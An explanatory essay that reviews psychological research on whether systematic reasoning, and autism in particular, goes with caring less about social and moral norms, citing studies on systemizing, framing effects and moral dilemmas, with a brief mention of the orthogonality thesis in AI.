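# Does Strong Systematic Reasoning Predict Indifference to Norms in Humans or Machines?

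## What does the question mean?

Systematic reasoning is deliberate thinking by rules, such as checking a proof, debugging a program or applying a statute to a case. Norms are a group's shared standards of what its members must, may and must not do. Many people believe that the more a mind relies on logic and rules, the less it cares about right, wrong and custom. They tend to picture a brilliant, cold calculator, and they often cite autistic people as a real example.

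Many norms are themselves rules, so it is as reasonable to expect someone drawn to rules to follow norms more strictly than other people do, and to be annoyed when others break them, as to expect indifference. Only evidence can decide between these expectations. The statistical claim to test is that people who score higher on some measure of systematic reasoning give norms less weight, on average. That could be true without the reasoning being the cause.

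The question matters for AI because of the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent with any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. The everyday belief goes further and holds that intelligence and moral concern work against each other.

### Forms of systematic reasoning

Studies of the link between systematic reasoning and norms mostly use one of three measures of reasoning, which are less alike than they sound.

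General intelligence is whatever lets some people do better than others across many mental tasks. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, a 2026 study, measures it with sixteen items that involve mentally rotating solid shapes, continuing series of letters and numbers, reasoning verbally, and completing visual patterns.

Cognitive reflection is the habit of stopping to check the first answer that comes to mind. In the best-known test item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave 4,407 people eight puzzles of this type. On a version with a drill and a hammer, 67% gave the tempting wrong answer and 26% got it right. When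 the researchers told people which answers were wrong and let them try again, the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. So some errors came from not checking, but most remained after the second try.

Intelligence and reflection overlap heavily. The 2026 study found a correlation of 0.62 between them, which is high for psychology. A correlation (r) is a number between −1 and 1. At 1, two scores rise together along a straight line. At 0, they have no straight-line relation, and below 0, high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. If both scores follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher intelligence score will also have the higher reflection score about 71 times in 100. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other, here about 38%.

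Researchers dispute whether reflection is a separate trait. Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, pooled earlier studies and found no sign of a distinct reflection factor. Intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variation in reflection scores. Meyer and colleagues also found a strong correlation, 0.75, between their reflection puzzles and an ordinary maths test. But when they put both scores in one statistical model, the maths test had more weight in predicting arithmetic skill (0.51 against 0.22), while the reflection test had more weight in predicting choices about delay and risk (0.23 against 0.09). The difference seems real, though modest compared with the overlap. Anyone who finds a link between reflection and moral behaviour therefore has to rule out intelligence as the explanation.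 *The cognitive basis of social behavior*, a 2015 study of how people treat one another, measured both reflection and intelligence for this reason.

Systemizing is a different sort of thing. It is the drive to analyse or build systems by finding their if-and-then rules, as *Social and non-social autism symptoms and trait domains are genetically dissociable* describes it, and researchers usually measure it with a self-report questionnaire, the Systemizing Quotient (SQ). One item in the short version used in *Systemisers are better at maths* is "I am fascinated by how machines work". Someone can be fascinated by machines and bad at understanding them. In one laboratory study, *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes*, SQ scores correlated with IQ at only 0.11, and at that level the picking-two-people game comes out at about 54 in 100, hardly better than a coin toss. Among 112 children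 in *The Empathizing-Systemizing Theory, Social Abilities, and Mathematical Achievement in Children*, the correlation was 0.07 with calculation and 0.16 with mathematical reasoning. (The link may be stronger in other groups; *Systemisers are better at maths* has its finding in its title.)

A result for one of these measures need not hold for another, even where the two overlap a good deal. For example, intelligence and reflection correlate at 0.62. Suppose intelligence also correlated at 0.2 with concern for norms. For any three scores A, B and C, r(A,C) lies within √((1 − r(A,B)²)(1 − r(B,C)²)) of r(A,B) × r(B,C). Here the product is 0.12 and the margin is 0.77, so the correlation between reflection and concern for norms could be anything from −0.64 to 0.89. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but the first two correlations do not determine even the sign of the third. They would constrain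 the result for systemizing even less, because systemizing barely correlates with IQ in these samples.

### Norms and the reasons people keep them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, revised 2025) describes norms as the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various members of a community. This definition covers both the ban on theft and rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation.

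Moral norms, such as the norm against causing needless harm, are supposed to bind everyone. Conventions, such as who wears which hat or how much eye contact to make with a superior, belong to a particular group at a particular time. Written rules are norms set down in a law, a contract or a staff handbook. These kinds overlap, since the ban on killing is both moral and written, and driving on the right is a convention that legislators turned into law. Scholars disagree about how best to sort norms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the dispute aside. A rough sorting is enough here. It matters mainly because contempt for a convention is poor evidence of contempt for morality, as a person who finds hat etiquette silly may be very strict about harm.

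People also confuse what is usual with what is right. In one of the experiments reviewed in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024), researchers told children between 4 and 13 that a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, with explanations such as "that's not allowed". Similarly, adults across 30 European countries who rated questionable acts like paying cash to avoid tax as more common also tended to rate them as easier to justify. Someone who lacks this tendency, and wants a reason before treating a habit as a duty, could easily seem indifferent to norms.

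Heyes starts from behaviour and objects to defining norms as rules stored in the head, because what is in the head is what psychologists are trying to find out. She counts three kinds of behaviour as normative. Compliance is acting in ways the group approves and avoiding what it forbids. Enforcement is reacting positively to other people's approved behaviour and negatively to their forbidden behaviour. Commentary is saying what people ought and ought not to do. In a queue, a person complies by waiting, enforces by glaring at someone who pushes in, and comments by saying that people should wait their turn.

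Most experiments measure only one of these. A questionnaire that asks whether an act is wrong measures commentary. A game in which players may share money measures compliance, and one in which they may pay to fine a cheat measures enforcement. The same person's results can differ across these measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who sincerely endorses feminism but still feels moved to comply with sexist norms and enforce them. "Cares less about norms" can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

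Heyes's theory of how children come to be normative does not fit easily with the everyday belief that strong reasoners are indifferent to norms. She proposes that young children first comply with norms and enforce them through simple learning processes that many animals share, such as repeating what earns a smile. Explicit thought about what one ought to do comes later. Children develop it by talking with adults and peers, using reasoning and cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person thinks or feels. On this account, reasoning is one of the ingredients of adult norm-keeping. Heyes offers the theory for testing against rivals, and it leaves open whether people who reason better also keep norms better.

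People may follow a norm for different reasons. Some want to avoid blame or look good. Others feel that they ought to, and Heyes gives the example of a diner who tips in a restaurant he will never visit again. Laboratory games try to isolate this sense of obligation by telling players that they are anonymous and will meet only once. Players still give one another more money than they need to. Some even pay to punish a cheat who will never find out about the punishment, so deterrence cannot be their motive.

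In these games, however, the experimenter is always watching. Heyes notes that in more natural settings, people in Western populations seldom make sacrifices to punish a wrong done to a stranger when nobody is looking. The games probably overstate the urge to punish, and some of what looks like conscience in a laboratory may be a wish to impress the researcher. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between people. If one person gives more in public than in private and another gives the same amount in both, they may feel much the same sense of obligation but differ in how much they care about being seen.

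### Not knowing, not caring and not managing

Suppose a guest walks across the carpet in his shoes in a house where everyone else wears socks. He may not know the norm, perhaps because he grew up where people keep their shoes on and he missed the row of boots by the door. He may know it and not care. Or he may have meant to take his shoes off but forgotten because the host was talking and the dog jumped up at him. His behavior is the same in each case, so it doesn't show whether he is indifferent to the norm.

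Indifference to norms here means knowing what a norm requires and giving it no weight. A guest who keeps his shoes on because he is carrying a sleeping child upstairs is not indifferent, because he gave the norm some weight but had a stronger reason to break it. A guest who thinks the custom of removing shoes is unfair to people with bad backs, and says so, is not indifferent either, because he is taking part in the commentary that Heyes describes.

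Research on norms supports separating these failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats acquiring norms, complying with them and enforcing them as separate propensities, each with its own open questions. In an influential model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, one mechanism learns norms from other people's behaviour and another supplies the motive to follow them. Heyes criticises this model but takes it as her starting point. On this model, a person could be slow to learn norms but well motivated to follow them. Carrying out an intention is a further step. Heyes gives the example of Victorian children who stood whenever an adult entered the room, until standing became a reflex they would have found hard to suppress even if told to stay seated.

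Counting broken norms does not show which failure caused them. To find indifference, a researcher has to establish that people knew what the norm required and were able to do it, and then check whether they did it. If a guest keeps their shoes on in a home where people take them off, for example, the easiest test is for the host to mention the shoes. A guest who did not know the norm or forgot it will usually take them off, while one who does not care about it will need some other reason to.

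### Autism and the size of a group difference

Autism is a condition of brain development that involves some degree of difficulty with social interaction and communication, along with features such as repetitive behaviour, intense and narrow interests, a focus on details or unusual reactions to sensations. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Autism* (2025) estimates that about 1 person in 127 worldwide was autistic in 2021. Some autistic people live independently and others need care all their lives. Clinicians once considered intellectual disability practically part of the condition, as *Autism, intelligence, language, and adaptive behavior, disentangling a complex relationship* recounts, while the popular image of the autistic logician is wrong in the opposite way. In *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues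 (2025) collected the records of autistic 8-year-olds across the United States. Among those with information on cognitive ability, 39.6% were in the range of intellectual disability (an IQ of 70 or below), 24.2% scored from 71 to 85, and 36.1% scored above 85. About 84% of the general population scores above 85, because IQ tests are designed to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Only 61.4% of the children had information on cognitive ability on record, and half of those had taken their latest test before they were about five and a half. Even with these limitations, the data clearly show that a high IQ is not a defining feature of autism.

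Whether autistic people are more inclined to systemize, as empathizing–systemizing theory holds, is a separate question, which researchers answer by comparing group averages. They usually divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, so that they can compare results from tests with different scales. For example, *Joint trajectories of anxiety and depression symptoms in an inception cohort* describes a Canadian cohort of autistic young people in which the 175 with IQ scores averaged 84.8. That is 15.2 points below the population average, and dividing by the population's standard deviation of 15 gives a standardised difference of about 1. Dividing by the cohort's own standard deviation of 18.7 gives 0.8, so the result depends on which standard deviation a study uses. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and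 0.8 is large.

Groups with very different average scores can still overlap a lot. Scores in the Canadian cohort ran from 41 to 131, and if they roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member would outscore a randomly chosen person from the general population about one time in four. With a standardised difference of 0.2 and equal spreads, a random member of the lower-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group 44 times in 100, and knowing a person's group barely helps predict their score.

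## Are autistic people more systematic reasoners?

To cite autistic people as proof that strong reasoners neglect norms is to assume that autistic people reason more systematically than others and that they care less about norms. If the first assumption is wrong, the second would be weak evidence about reasoning even if it were true. The best-known support for the first comes from the Cambridge psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, whose empathizing–systemizing theory describes people by the strength of those two drives.

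### Empathizing–systemizing theory

Empathizing-systemizing theory attributes autistic people's social difficulties to low empathizing, and their narrow interests, repetitive actions and specialised skills to high systemizing. Systemizing lets a person predict and control what a system does, according to *The Empathy and Systemizing Quotient* (2015). Empathizing combines cognitive empathy with affective empathy, the tendency to respond to another person's feelings with a fitting emotion.

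The Systemizing Quotient (SQ) has a counterpart for empathizing, the Empathy Quotient (EQ). The EQ has 40 scored items and the revised SQ has 75 (Greenberg, Holt and colleagues, 2024, *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*). People say how far they agree with each statement. A strong answer in the empathizing or systemizing direction earns two points and a slight one earns one, so the maximum score is 80 on the EQ and 150 on the revised SQ.

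The theory then combines the two scores into a difference score, D. In the theory's largest test, *Testing the Empathizing–Systemizing theory of sex differences*, Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues (2018) used ten-item versions of both questionnaires, each with a maximum score of 20. They subtracted the average SQ score of non-autistic people from each person's SQ score and divided the result by 20 to get S. They did the same with EQ scores to get E. D is S − E, so a positive D means that a person's systemizing is higher, relative to those averages, than their empathizing.

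Researchers rank people by D and divide them into five cognitive types. The lowest 2.5% are Extreme Type E, the next 32.5% are Type E, the middle 30% are Type B (balanced), the next 32.5% are Type S, and the top 2.5% are Extreme Type S. These cut-offs are conventions and don't match any natural boundaries in the data. Baron-Cohen's group used to call these "brain types" but now prefers "cognitive types" because the sorting relies on questionnaires, not brain measurements.

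On average, men score higher than women on the SQ and lower on the EQ. The "extreme male brain" theory holds that autistic people of either sex show, on average, a more extreme form of this male pattern. Despite the theory's broad name, *Why Are Autism Spectrum Conditions More Prevalent in Males?* (2011) limits it to empathizing and systemizing, so the theory does not predict, for example, that autistic people will be unusually aggressive.

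The 2018 study used data from 671,606 people who filled in the questionnaires on a website for a British television documentary about autism. Of these, 36,648 reported an autism diagnosis. Autistic men averaged 8.07 on the short SQ and non-autistic men 6.73, a standardised difference of 0.30. For women the averages were 7.09 and 5.45, a difference of 0.39. The standardised differences in empathizing were larger, with autistic men 0.41 and autistic women 0.51 below non-autistic people of the same sex. The percentage of each group in each type was as follows.

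| Cognitive type | Non-autistic men | Autistic men | Non-autistic women | Autistic women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Type E | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Type E | 24 | 13 | 40 | 22 |
| Type B | 31 | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| Type S | 40 | 51 | 26 | 42 |
| Extreme Type S | 4 | 11 | 2 | 8 |

Autistic people were clearly more likely than non-autistic people to have a systemizing profile, and several times more likely to have an extreme one. But only about one autistic man in nine had an extreme systemizing profile, and nearly a quarter of autistic women had an empathizing profile. On the SQ alone, a randomly chosen autistic man would outscore a randomly chosen non-autistic man about 58 times in 100, if the scores follow bell curves.

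More than 5% of the volunteers for an autism documentary reported a diagnosis, against about 1% of the population, and some of the others may have volunteered because they recognised autistic traits in themselves. That would shrink the measured gaps between autistic and non-autistic volunteers. Szakal and Crespi (2026) pooled 34 studies in *Does the Extreme Male Brain Hypothesis of Autism Apply More to Females* and found larger gaps. On systemizing, autistic men scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than non-autistic men, and autistic women 0.68 higher than non-autistic women. On empathizing, the gaps were 1.48 and 1.87. Szakal and Crespi consider the theory strongly supported. Their figures also show that autistic people differ from others on these questionnaires mostly in their answers about empathizing.

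### Criticisms of the theory

Many SQ items measure what people find interesting rather than what they are good at. This is reasonable if systemizing is a drive, as Baron-Cohen's group defines it. But the group also says the extreme male brain theory predicts "at least average aptitude in systemizing", and a questionnaire about interests cannot establish aptitude.

Interests also follow gender stereotypes. If boys grow up with engines and girls do not, a questionnaire with many items about engines will show a sex difference in systemizing even if both sexes think the same way. Baron-Cohen's group accepted part of this point when it revised the SQ in 2006, adding items from areas of life that more often interest women. Critics such as the psychologist Cordelia Fine go further and accuse research of this kind of "neurosexism", meaning that it presents stereotypes as brain science. Greenberg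 and colleagues reply that the theory concerns group averages, that the differences probably reflect both biology and culture, and that it would be wrong to prejudge any job applicant by sex. This reply addresses the charge of sexism better than the objection about measurement. They do list self-report among their study's limitations, along with its restriction to autistic people who could complete an online survey, which leaves out many with intellectual disability. The study's very large sample makes its averages more precise, but the questionnaire still measures reported interests rather than reasoning.

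The difference score, D, mixes two traits. A person could score 6 on the short SQ, almost exactly the non-autistic average, and 2 on the short EQ, where the average is about 10. S would be close to 0 and E about −0.4, so D would be about 0.4, well within Type S. This person would have a "systemizing" profile but an ordinary interest in systems. In the 2018 study, about 60% of the gap in D between autistic and non-autistic people of the same sex came from lower empathizing scores, and about 40% from higher systemizing scores. The two traits are also nearly independent. They correlated at −0.21 among non-autistic people in the main sample and at −0.015 in a second sample of 14,354 people, so a low score on one does little to predict the other. SQ scores, rather than types, are therefore the relevant evidence on whether autistic people are systematic reasoners.

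Researchers also disagree about causes. Baron-Cohen's group holds that testosterone before birth helps to explain both scores, and cites studies linking autism to raised levels of steroid hormones in the womb. Other researchers have failed to find the link. In 2016 Karson Kung and colleagues, also at Cambridge, found no difference in autistic traits between girls with a condition that exposes them to high levels of male hormones before birth and girls without it. This dispute matters much less here than it does for the biology of autism, because a hormonal cause for high SQ scores would not show that high scorers reason better.

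A strong link between SQ scores and performance would show a talent for systems, but the link looks weak. SQ scores barely correlated with IQ or with children's calculation in the studies described earlier. Occupation is another rough check. Among non-autistic people in the 2018 study, those working in science, technology, engineering and mathematics scored 1.27 points higher on the short SQ than those in other jobs. Autistic people also scored higher on the SQ than non-autistic people, but they were no more likely to work in these fields. Employers' prejudice or the difficulty of job interviews could partly explain this, so the result alone does not rule out a talent for systems, and tests of reasoning are better evidence.

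### Framing and decoys

One line of experiments, on the framing effect, does seem to show autistic people reasoning more logically than others. The framing effect is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In the version illustrated in *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* (2016), a player receives £50 and has four seconds to choose between a gamble and a sure option, which is worded either as "keep £20" or as "lose £30". Both leave the player with £20, but people tend to gamble more when the sure option is worded as a loss.

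Harrison, De Martino and colleagues (2008), in *Enhanced Rationality & Behavioral Invariance in Autism*, gave a task of this kind to 14 autistic people and 15 others of similar age, sex and IQ. The wording swayed the autistic group much less. The researchers also measured changes in sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. This response differed between gains and losses only in the comparison group.

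Fourteen people is a very small sample, but some later studies found the same result. The 2016 study found it even when the comparison group had similar levels of alexithymia (difficulty identifying one's own emotions). In *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts* (2024), the framing effect was 5% in the autistic group and 24.7% in the comparison group.

Decoys can also sway people's choices. When shoppers are choosing between a USB drive that holds more and one that lasts longer, adding a third drive that is slightly worse than the long-lasting one in both respects makes the long-lasting one more popular, although almost nobody buys the third. A shopper with settled preferences should ignore the decoy. Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017), in *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, showed 90 autistic and 212 non-autistic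 adults ten pairs of products. Each pair appeared twice, with a decoy favouring first one product and then the other. The autistic group chose the same product both times more often, with a standardised difference of 0.60. In the general population, people with many autistic traits were also more consistent than people with few, but the difference was smaller, at 0.31.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the two groups differed in more than autism. The autistic participants came from a university's research database and the others from a market-research panel. The panel members seem to have been less attentive, since the researchers excluded 41 of them for failing simple attention checks, compared with only three autistic volunteers. The autistic group also scored much higher on a 16-item reasoning test (10.8 against 7.3). The difference in consistency remained when Farmer and colleagues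 adjusted for reasoning scores and, in a separate analysis, for careless answers.

They also tested whether the autistic participants were just repeating their earlier choices. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* (2018) raises that possibility for gambling tasks, where autistic adults chose more consistently between some gambles of equal value. But in the decoy experiment, the autistic group was less swayed by the decoy even the first time a pair appeared, when there was no earlier choice to repeat.

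The evidence is against the idea that autistic people see through these tricks by thinking harder. Harrison and colleagues found no correlation between resistance to framing and scores on a test of cognitive reflection. Farmer and colleagues found that autistic people took longer to choose, about 24 seconds against 18, but slower people were no more consistent, and adjusting for speed hardly changed the group difference in consistency. The autistic participants seem to have judged each option more on its own and less by comparison with the others. Economists call this rational, but Farmer and colleagues point out that it makes less use of the other options on a shelf, which can carry real information about what a good deal looks like.

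### The dual-process theory of autism

Dual-process theories divide thought into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberative kind. The dual-process theory of autism holds that autistic people lean towards deliberation and away from intuition. Brosnan, Lewton and Ashwin (2016), in *Reasoning on the Autism Spectrum*, supported it with a study of 95 people with varying levels of autistic traits and another of 17 autistic and 18 non-autistic males. In a larger experiment, reported in *Thinking, fast and slow on the autism spectrum*, 74 autistic young people gave more correct answers and fewer tempting wrong ones on reflection puzzles than 132 others did, with or without time pressure. Rozenkrantz, D'Mello and Gabrieli (2021), in *Enhanced rationality in autism spectrum disorder*, argued more generally that autistic people's judgments are more objective and their decisions less biased.

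The early studies had a serious weakness in how they chose their participants. Morsanyi and Hamilton (2023), in *The Development of Intuitive and Analytic Thinking in Autism*, point out that the studies that found more correct answers among autistic participants had not matched the groups on cognitive ability, which strongly predicts scores on these puzzles. The autistic participants also came from a summer school for students considering university. They may have scored higher because they knew more maths, since the classic puzzles are arithmetic and autism diagnoses are several times more common among mathematics undergraduates than among students of medicine, law and social science.

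Morsanyi and Hamilton recruited 54 autistic and 77 non-autistic people from the same schools and university courses in Northern Ireland, and matched the two groups on ability. The groups gave the same proportions of correct answers and of tempting wrong ones.

The most thorough test is by Taylor, Farmer and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Fast and Slow Processing in Autism*, a team that included the lead researcher of the decoy study. They ran four studies with 1,192 people in all. Three looked for a link between autistic traits and reflection in students and the general public. The fourth compared 200 autistic adults with 200 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and cognitive ability. Everyone in that comparison solved seven numerical puzzles and ten verbal ones, which need no arithmetic. In one of the verbal puzzles, Mary's father has five daughters, four of them called Nana, Nene,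 Nini and Nono, and the question is what the fifth is called. (People who hurry say Nunu.)

The autistic group scored an average of 0.16 points higher on the numerical puzzles and 0.49 points lower on the verbal ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the team's analysis, the numerical results were about seven times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. For the verbal results, the ratio was under three, which is weak evidence either way. The comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.28, so it could have missed a very small advantage. In one of the other studies, people with more autistic traits did slightly better on the numerical puzzles, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

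The groups did differ in how they described themselves. On a questionnaire scored from 20 to 100, autistic people rated their intuitive thinking about eight points lower than non-autistic people did, but rated their deliberative thinking about the same. The contrast between self-description and performance was sharper in a smaller study, *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* (Bastan, Beck and Surtees, 2024), which compared 24 autistic adults with 24 non-autistic adults. The autistic group reported much less intuition (a standardised difference of 1.01), yet gave more of the tempting wrong answers, with a median of four out of seven compared with two.

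One possible explanation is that the questionnaire asks about "hunches" and first impressions of people, so autistic participants may have been thinking of difficult conversations rather than puzzles. Another, suggested by Bastan and colleagues, is that some participants may have absorbed the stereotype that autistic people are overly logical and described themselves to match it. If that is right, the stereotype helps produce the self-reports that researchers then cite as evidence for it. The stereotype could also affect answers on the SQ, but none of these studies tested that.

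Tasks that measure how much evidence people want before deciding have given mixed results. In *Paranoia and Data-Gathering Biases in Autism* (2024), people drew beads one at a time and decided which of two jars the beads came from. The 39 autistic adults asked for more beads than the 64 non-autistic adults. An earlier study by Jänsch and Hare found the opposite, with autistic adults often deciding after a single bead.

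### A rival view, and the savant stereotype

In Conversations with Tyler's *Michelle Dawson on Autism and Atypicality* (2018), Dawson, an autistic autism researcher in Montreal, describes autism as atypical processing of all information, social or not, from the senses or from memory. She rejects the idea that autistic minds are strong on systems and weak on people. She thinks a typical brain edits information to make it manageable, and the big picture automatically overrides the details. In an autistic brain this override is optional, so the person keeps more possibilities in mind. She says this is strictly her own view and doubts that anyone would agree with her.

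Dawson's example is the Penrose triangle, a drawing of an object that could not exist. Autistic people tend to be better at copying such figures and, when asked, know that the object is impossible, although some researchers took their copying skill as a sign that they miss the overall structure. Dawson's account also fits the framing results, because someone who keeps both descriptions of a choice in mind is more likely to notice that "keep £20" and "lose £30" are the same offer, and need not be more deliberative to do so. It therefore fits the combination of steadier choices and ordinary reflection scores better than the dual-process theory does. But it is harder to test, because considering more possibilities could help on one task and hurt on another, so testing it requires predicting in advance which will happen.

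Her view also changes how to think about savants, people with an extraordinary skill, such as multiplying large numbers in their heads, that stands out against their other abilities. Most autistic people are not savants, though films and novels have made the savant a standard image of autism. In a survey that the psychologist Bernard Rimland reported in 1978, parents described such skills in about 10% of some 5,400 autistic children. Patricia Howlin and colleagues found a higher rate in 2009, 28.5% of 137 autistic people, but they also counted anyone with a single outstanding score on part of an IQ test. A savant skill is also not the same as skill in reasoning. Picking out the notes in a chord by ear, for example, is a remarkable ability but not deliberate, rule-based thought. Dawson mentions the musician Derek Paravicini, who is blind and autistic and performs brilliantly, and whom others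 consider intellectually disabled.

### How far the premise holds

Autistic people report a stronger drive to systemize, by about a third to two-thirds of a standard deviation in the pooled studies. Their choices may also be less swayed by wording or decoys. But the better tests show no sign that autistic people reflect more than others of similar cognitive ability, and as a group they are far more likely than average to have an intellectual disability. So if autistic people turned out to care less about norms, superior logic would be a poor explanation. Their interest in systems could still explain it, but the early evidence suggests the opposite. Among the autistic people whom Greenberg, Holt and colleagues studied in 2024, those who systemized more also tended to attach more importance to fairness.

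## Do autistic people judge right and wrong differently?

Much of the research on autism and morality is based on the idea that moral judgment depends on understanding other minds. On this view, a child learns that hitting is wrong partly by working out what the victim feels and what the hitter meant to do. Autistic people often find it harder to work out what others are thinking, so researchers expected them to judge right and wrong differently. *Morality in autism spectrum disorder* (Dempsey, Moore and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 studies of moral decision-making in autistic children and adults, whose results varied. It recommended that future researchers try theories that do not assume a deficit.

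Indifference to norms would look different in each task, so the results are easier to understand one task at a time. All of these tasks measure what people say about right and wrong, which may differ from what they do.

### Moral rules and conventions

In the simplest task, a researcher describes a child who hits another child and a child who talks out of turn in class, then asks whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most children say hitting would still be wrong but talking out of turn would be fine. Someone who saw all norms as arbitrary instructions would have no reason to treat the two acts differently.

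The psychologist James Blair studied this distinction in autistic children in 1996, and others have since studied it in adults. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* (Patil, Melsbach and colleagues, 2016) summarises this work and concludes that autistic children and adults draw the distinction largely as other people do. The overview in the eye-tracking study *Visual Encoding of Social Cues Contributes to Moral Reasoning* agrees, with one exception.

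The exception is a study by Zalla (2011), who asked autistic adults about disgusting acts as well as moral and conventional violations. They judged the disgusting acts to be as wrong as the harmful ones, while non-autistic people judged them less wrong. If this is an error, it is the opposite of indifference, because it means judging more acts to be seriously wrong.

Autistic people may also reach the usual judgment in a different way. Patil and colleagues note that autistic people tend to justify the distinction by citing rules, while non-autistic people more often mention the victim's suffering. People who give either reason are giving weight to the norm, though citing a rule may sound colder.

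### Accidents and intentions

Suppose a cook seasons a guest's soup from a jar that someone else mislabelled "sesame". The jar contains ground peanuts, and the guest becomes seriously ill. Most adults judge this cook much less harshly than one who used peanuts on purpose. To do so, they have to weigh what the cook believed against what happened to the guest.

Researchers test this with stories that vary intention and outcome separately, covering harmless acts, failed attempts to harm, accidental harm and intentional harm. *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (Moran, Young and colleagues, 2011) used this method to study why many autistic adults without intellectual disability have difficulty in real social life even though they pass laboratory tests of whether they understand other people's beliefs. It found that when autistic adults judged accidents, they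 gave too little weight to the person's innocent intention and, as a result, too much to the bad outcome.

The Transmitter's *‘Mind blindness’ affects moral reasoning in autism* reported an overly strong view from Raphael Bernier, of the University of Washington, that the autistic adults' ability to reason in these moral scenarios was absent, not merely delayed. *Integrating intention and context*, a 2012 study of about 30 adults, found no significant difference between autistic and non-autistic people on any of the four kinds of story. Both groups judged accidental harm more permissible than intentional harm, and they did equally well on a questionnaire about what social norms allow. But a study with about 15 people in each group will more often than not miss a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, so this result does not refute Moran's.

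A more recent study, *Dual process in moral decision making in autistic adults without intellectual disability* (Rajerison, Desnavailles and colleagues, 2025), again found a difference, but in only one of six moral dilemmas. In that dilemma, which involved an accidental collision, the 30 autistic and 31 non-autistic adults differed significantly in how acceptable they found the action. One significant result among many comparisons could easily be chance, but it is striking that the difference appeared in the dilemma about an accident.

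The difference probably exists, though its size is uncertain and it may depend on the story, but its direction matters more here. Patil and colleagues describe a series of studies in which autistic people judged accidental harm more harshly than others did. They attribute this to a strong reaction to the victim's suffering and a weaker grasp of the innocent intention that would offset it. The review *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism* describes another study in which autistic adults judged the betrayal of an embarrassing secret more strictly than others did, whether it was deliberate or accidental. Someone who gave norms no weight would, if anything, be more lenient about accidents.

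### Sacrificial dilemmas

The popular image of the cold calculator best fits a different kind of problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Philosophers call the choice to sacrifice one person for five "utilitarian" because it results in the fewest deaths. Most people would pull the switch but would not push someone.

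A popular explanation is that people have a strong emotional reaction against pushing someone, but when they deliberate more slowly, they count lives and favour pushing. If autistic people felt less and calculated more, we would expect them to choose to push more often.

An early study, *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults*, found that autistic adults gave the utilitarian answer to a moral dilemma more often than others and reported weaker emotional reactions to it, although they rated the act about as appropriate as others did. Those who gave the utilitarian answer were also worse at inferring what other people think. But Patil and colleagues point out that the study used only one dilemma of each type, so the result could reflect something peculiar to those two stories.

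Patil and colleagues used six dilemmas of each type. Fifteen autistic and 16 non-autistic adults completed them, and both groups were much more willing to cause a death at a distance than with their own hands. On the hands-on dilemmas, autistic participants chose to sacrifice someone about 12 percentage points less often than the others. The difference was not significant, and the data were compatible with anything from 27 points less often to about 4 points more often. The autistic group also reported stronger emotional arousal, by about one standard deviation. (They reported more arousal at practical problems with no moral content too, so this was not a special sensitivity to morality.)

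The averages may be similar because autistic traits and alexithymia have opposite effects. Seven of the 15 autistic participants scored above the clinical cut-off for alexithymia, and none of the non-autistic participants did. Patil and colleagues estimated the separate effects of autistic traits and alexithymia within the autistic group, adjusting for age, gender and depression. Scoring one standard deviation higher in autistic traits was associated with making fewer utilitarian choices, by about 0.70 standard deviations, while scoring one standard deviation higher in alexithymia was associated with making more, by about 0.84.

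Patil and colleagues attribute these effects to different feelings. People with more autistic traits reported more personal distress in tense social situations, which makes violence hard to contemplate. People with more alexithymia tended to report less concern for others, which makes violence easier to contemplate. This could explain why studies conflict. An autistic group with many alexithymic members might look ruthless, and one with few might look unusually reluctant to do harm, though neither result would be much evidence about autism itself. However, the analysis has five predictors and only 15 people, so its estimates can change a great deal if two or three people answer differently.

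In the same study, autistic participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning tended to refuse the sacrifice more often (a correlation of −0.46 with utilitarian choices), while higher scorers among the other participants tended to accept it more often (0.39). Neither correlation was significant, but the difference between them was. Patil and colleagues suggest that autistic people use their reasoning skills to follow the rule against harm. On a vocabulary test, higher scorers in both groups refused more often. If these patterns hold up in larger samples, autistic people who reason better would tend to follow a moral rule more strictly.

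Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, recruited 25 autistic and 22 non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia. The participants rated how acceptable it would be to say each of 100 statements to another person, such as "I could easily hurt you" and "I bought you a present". The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

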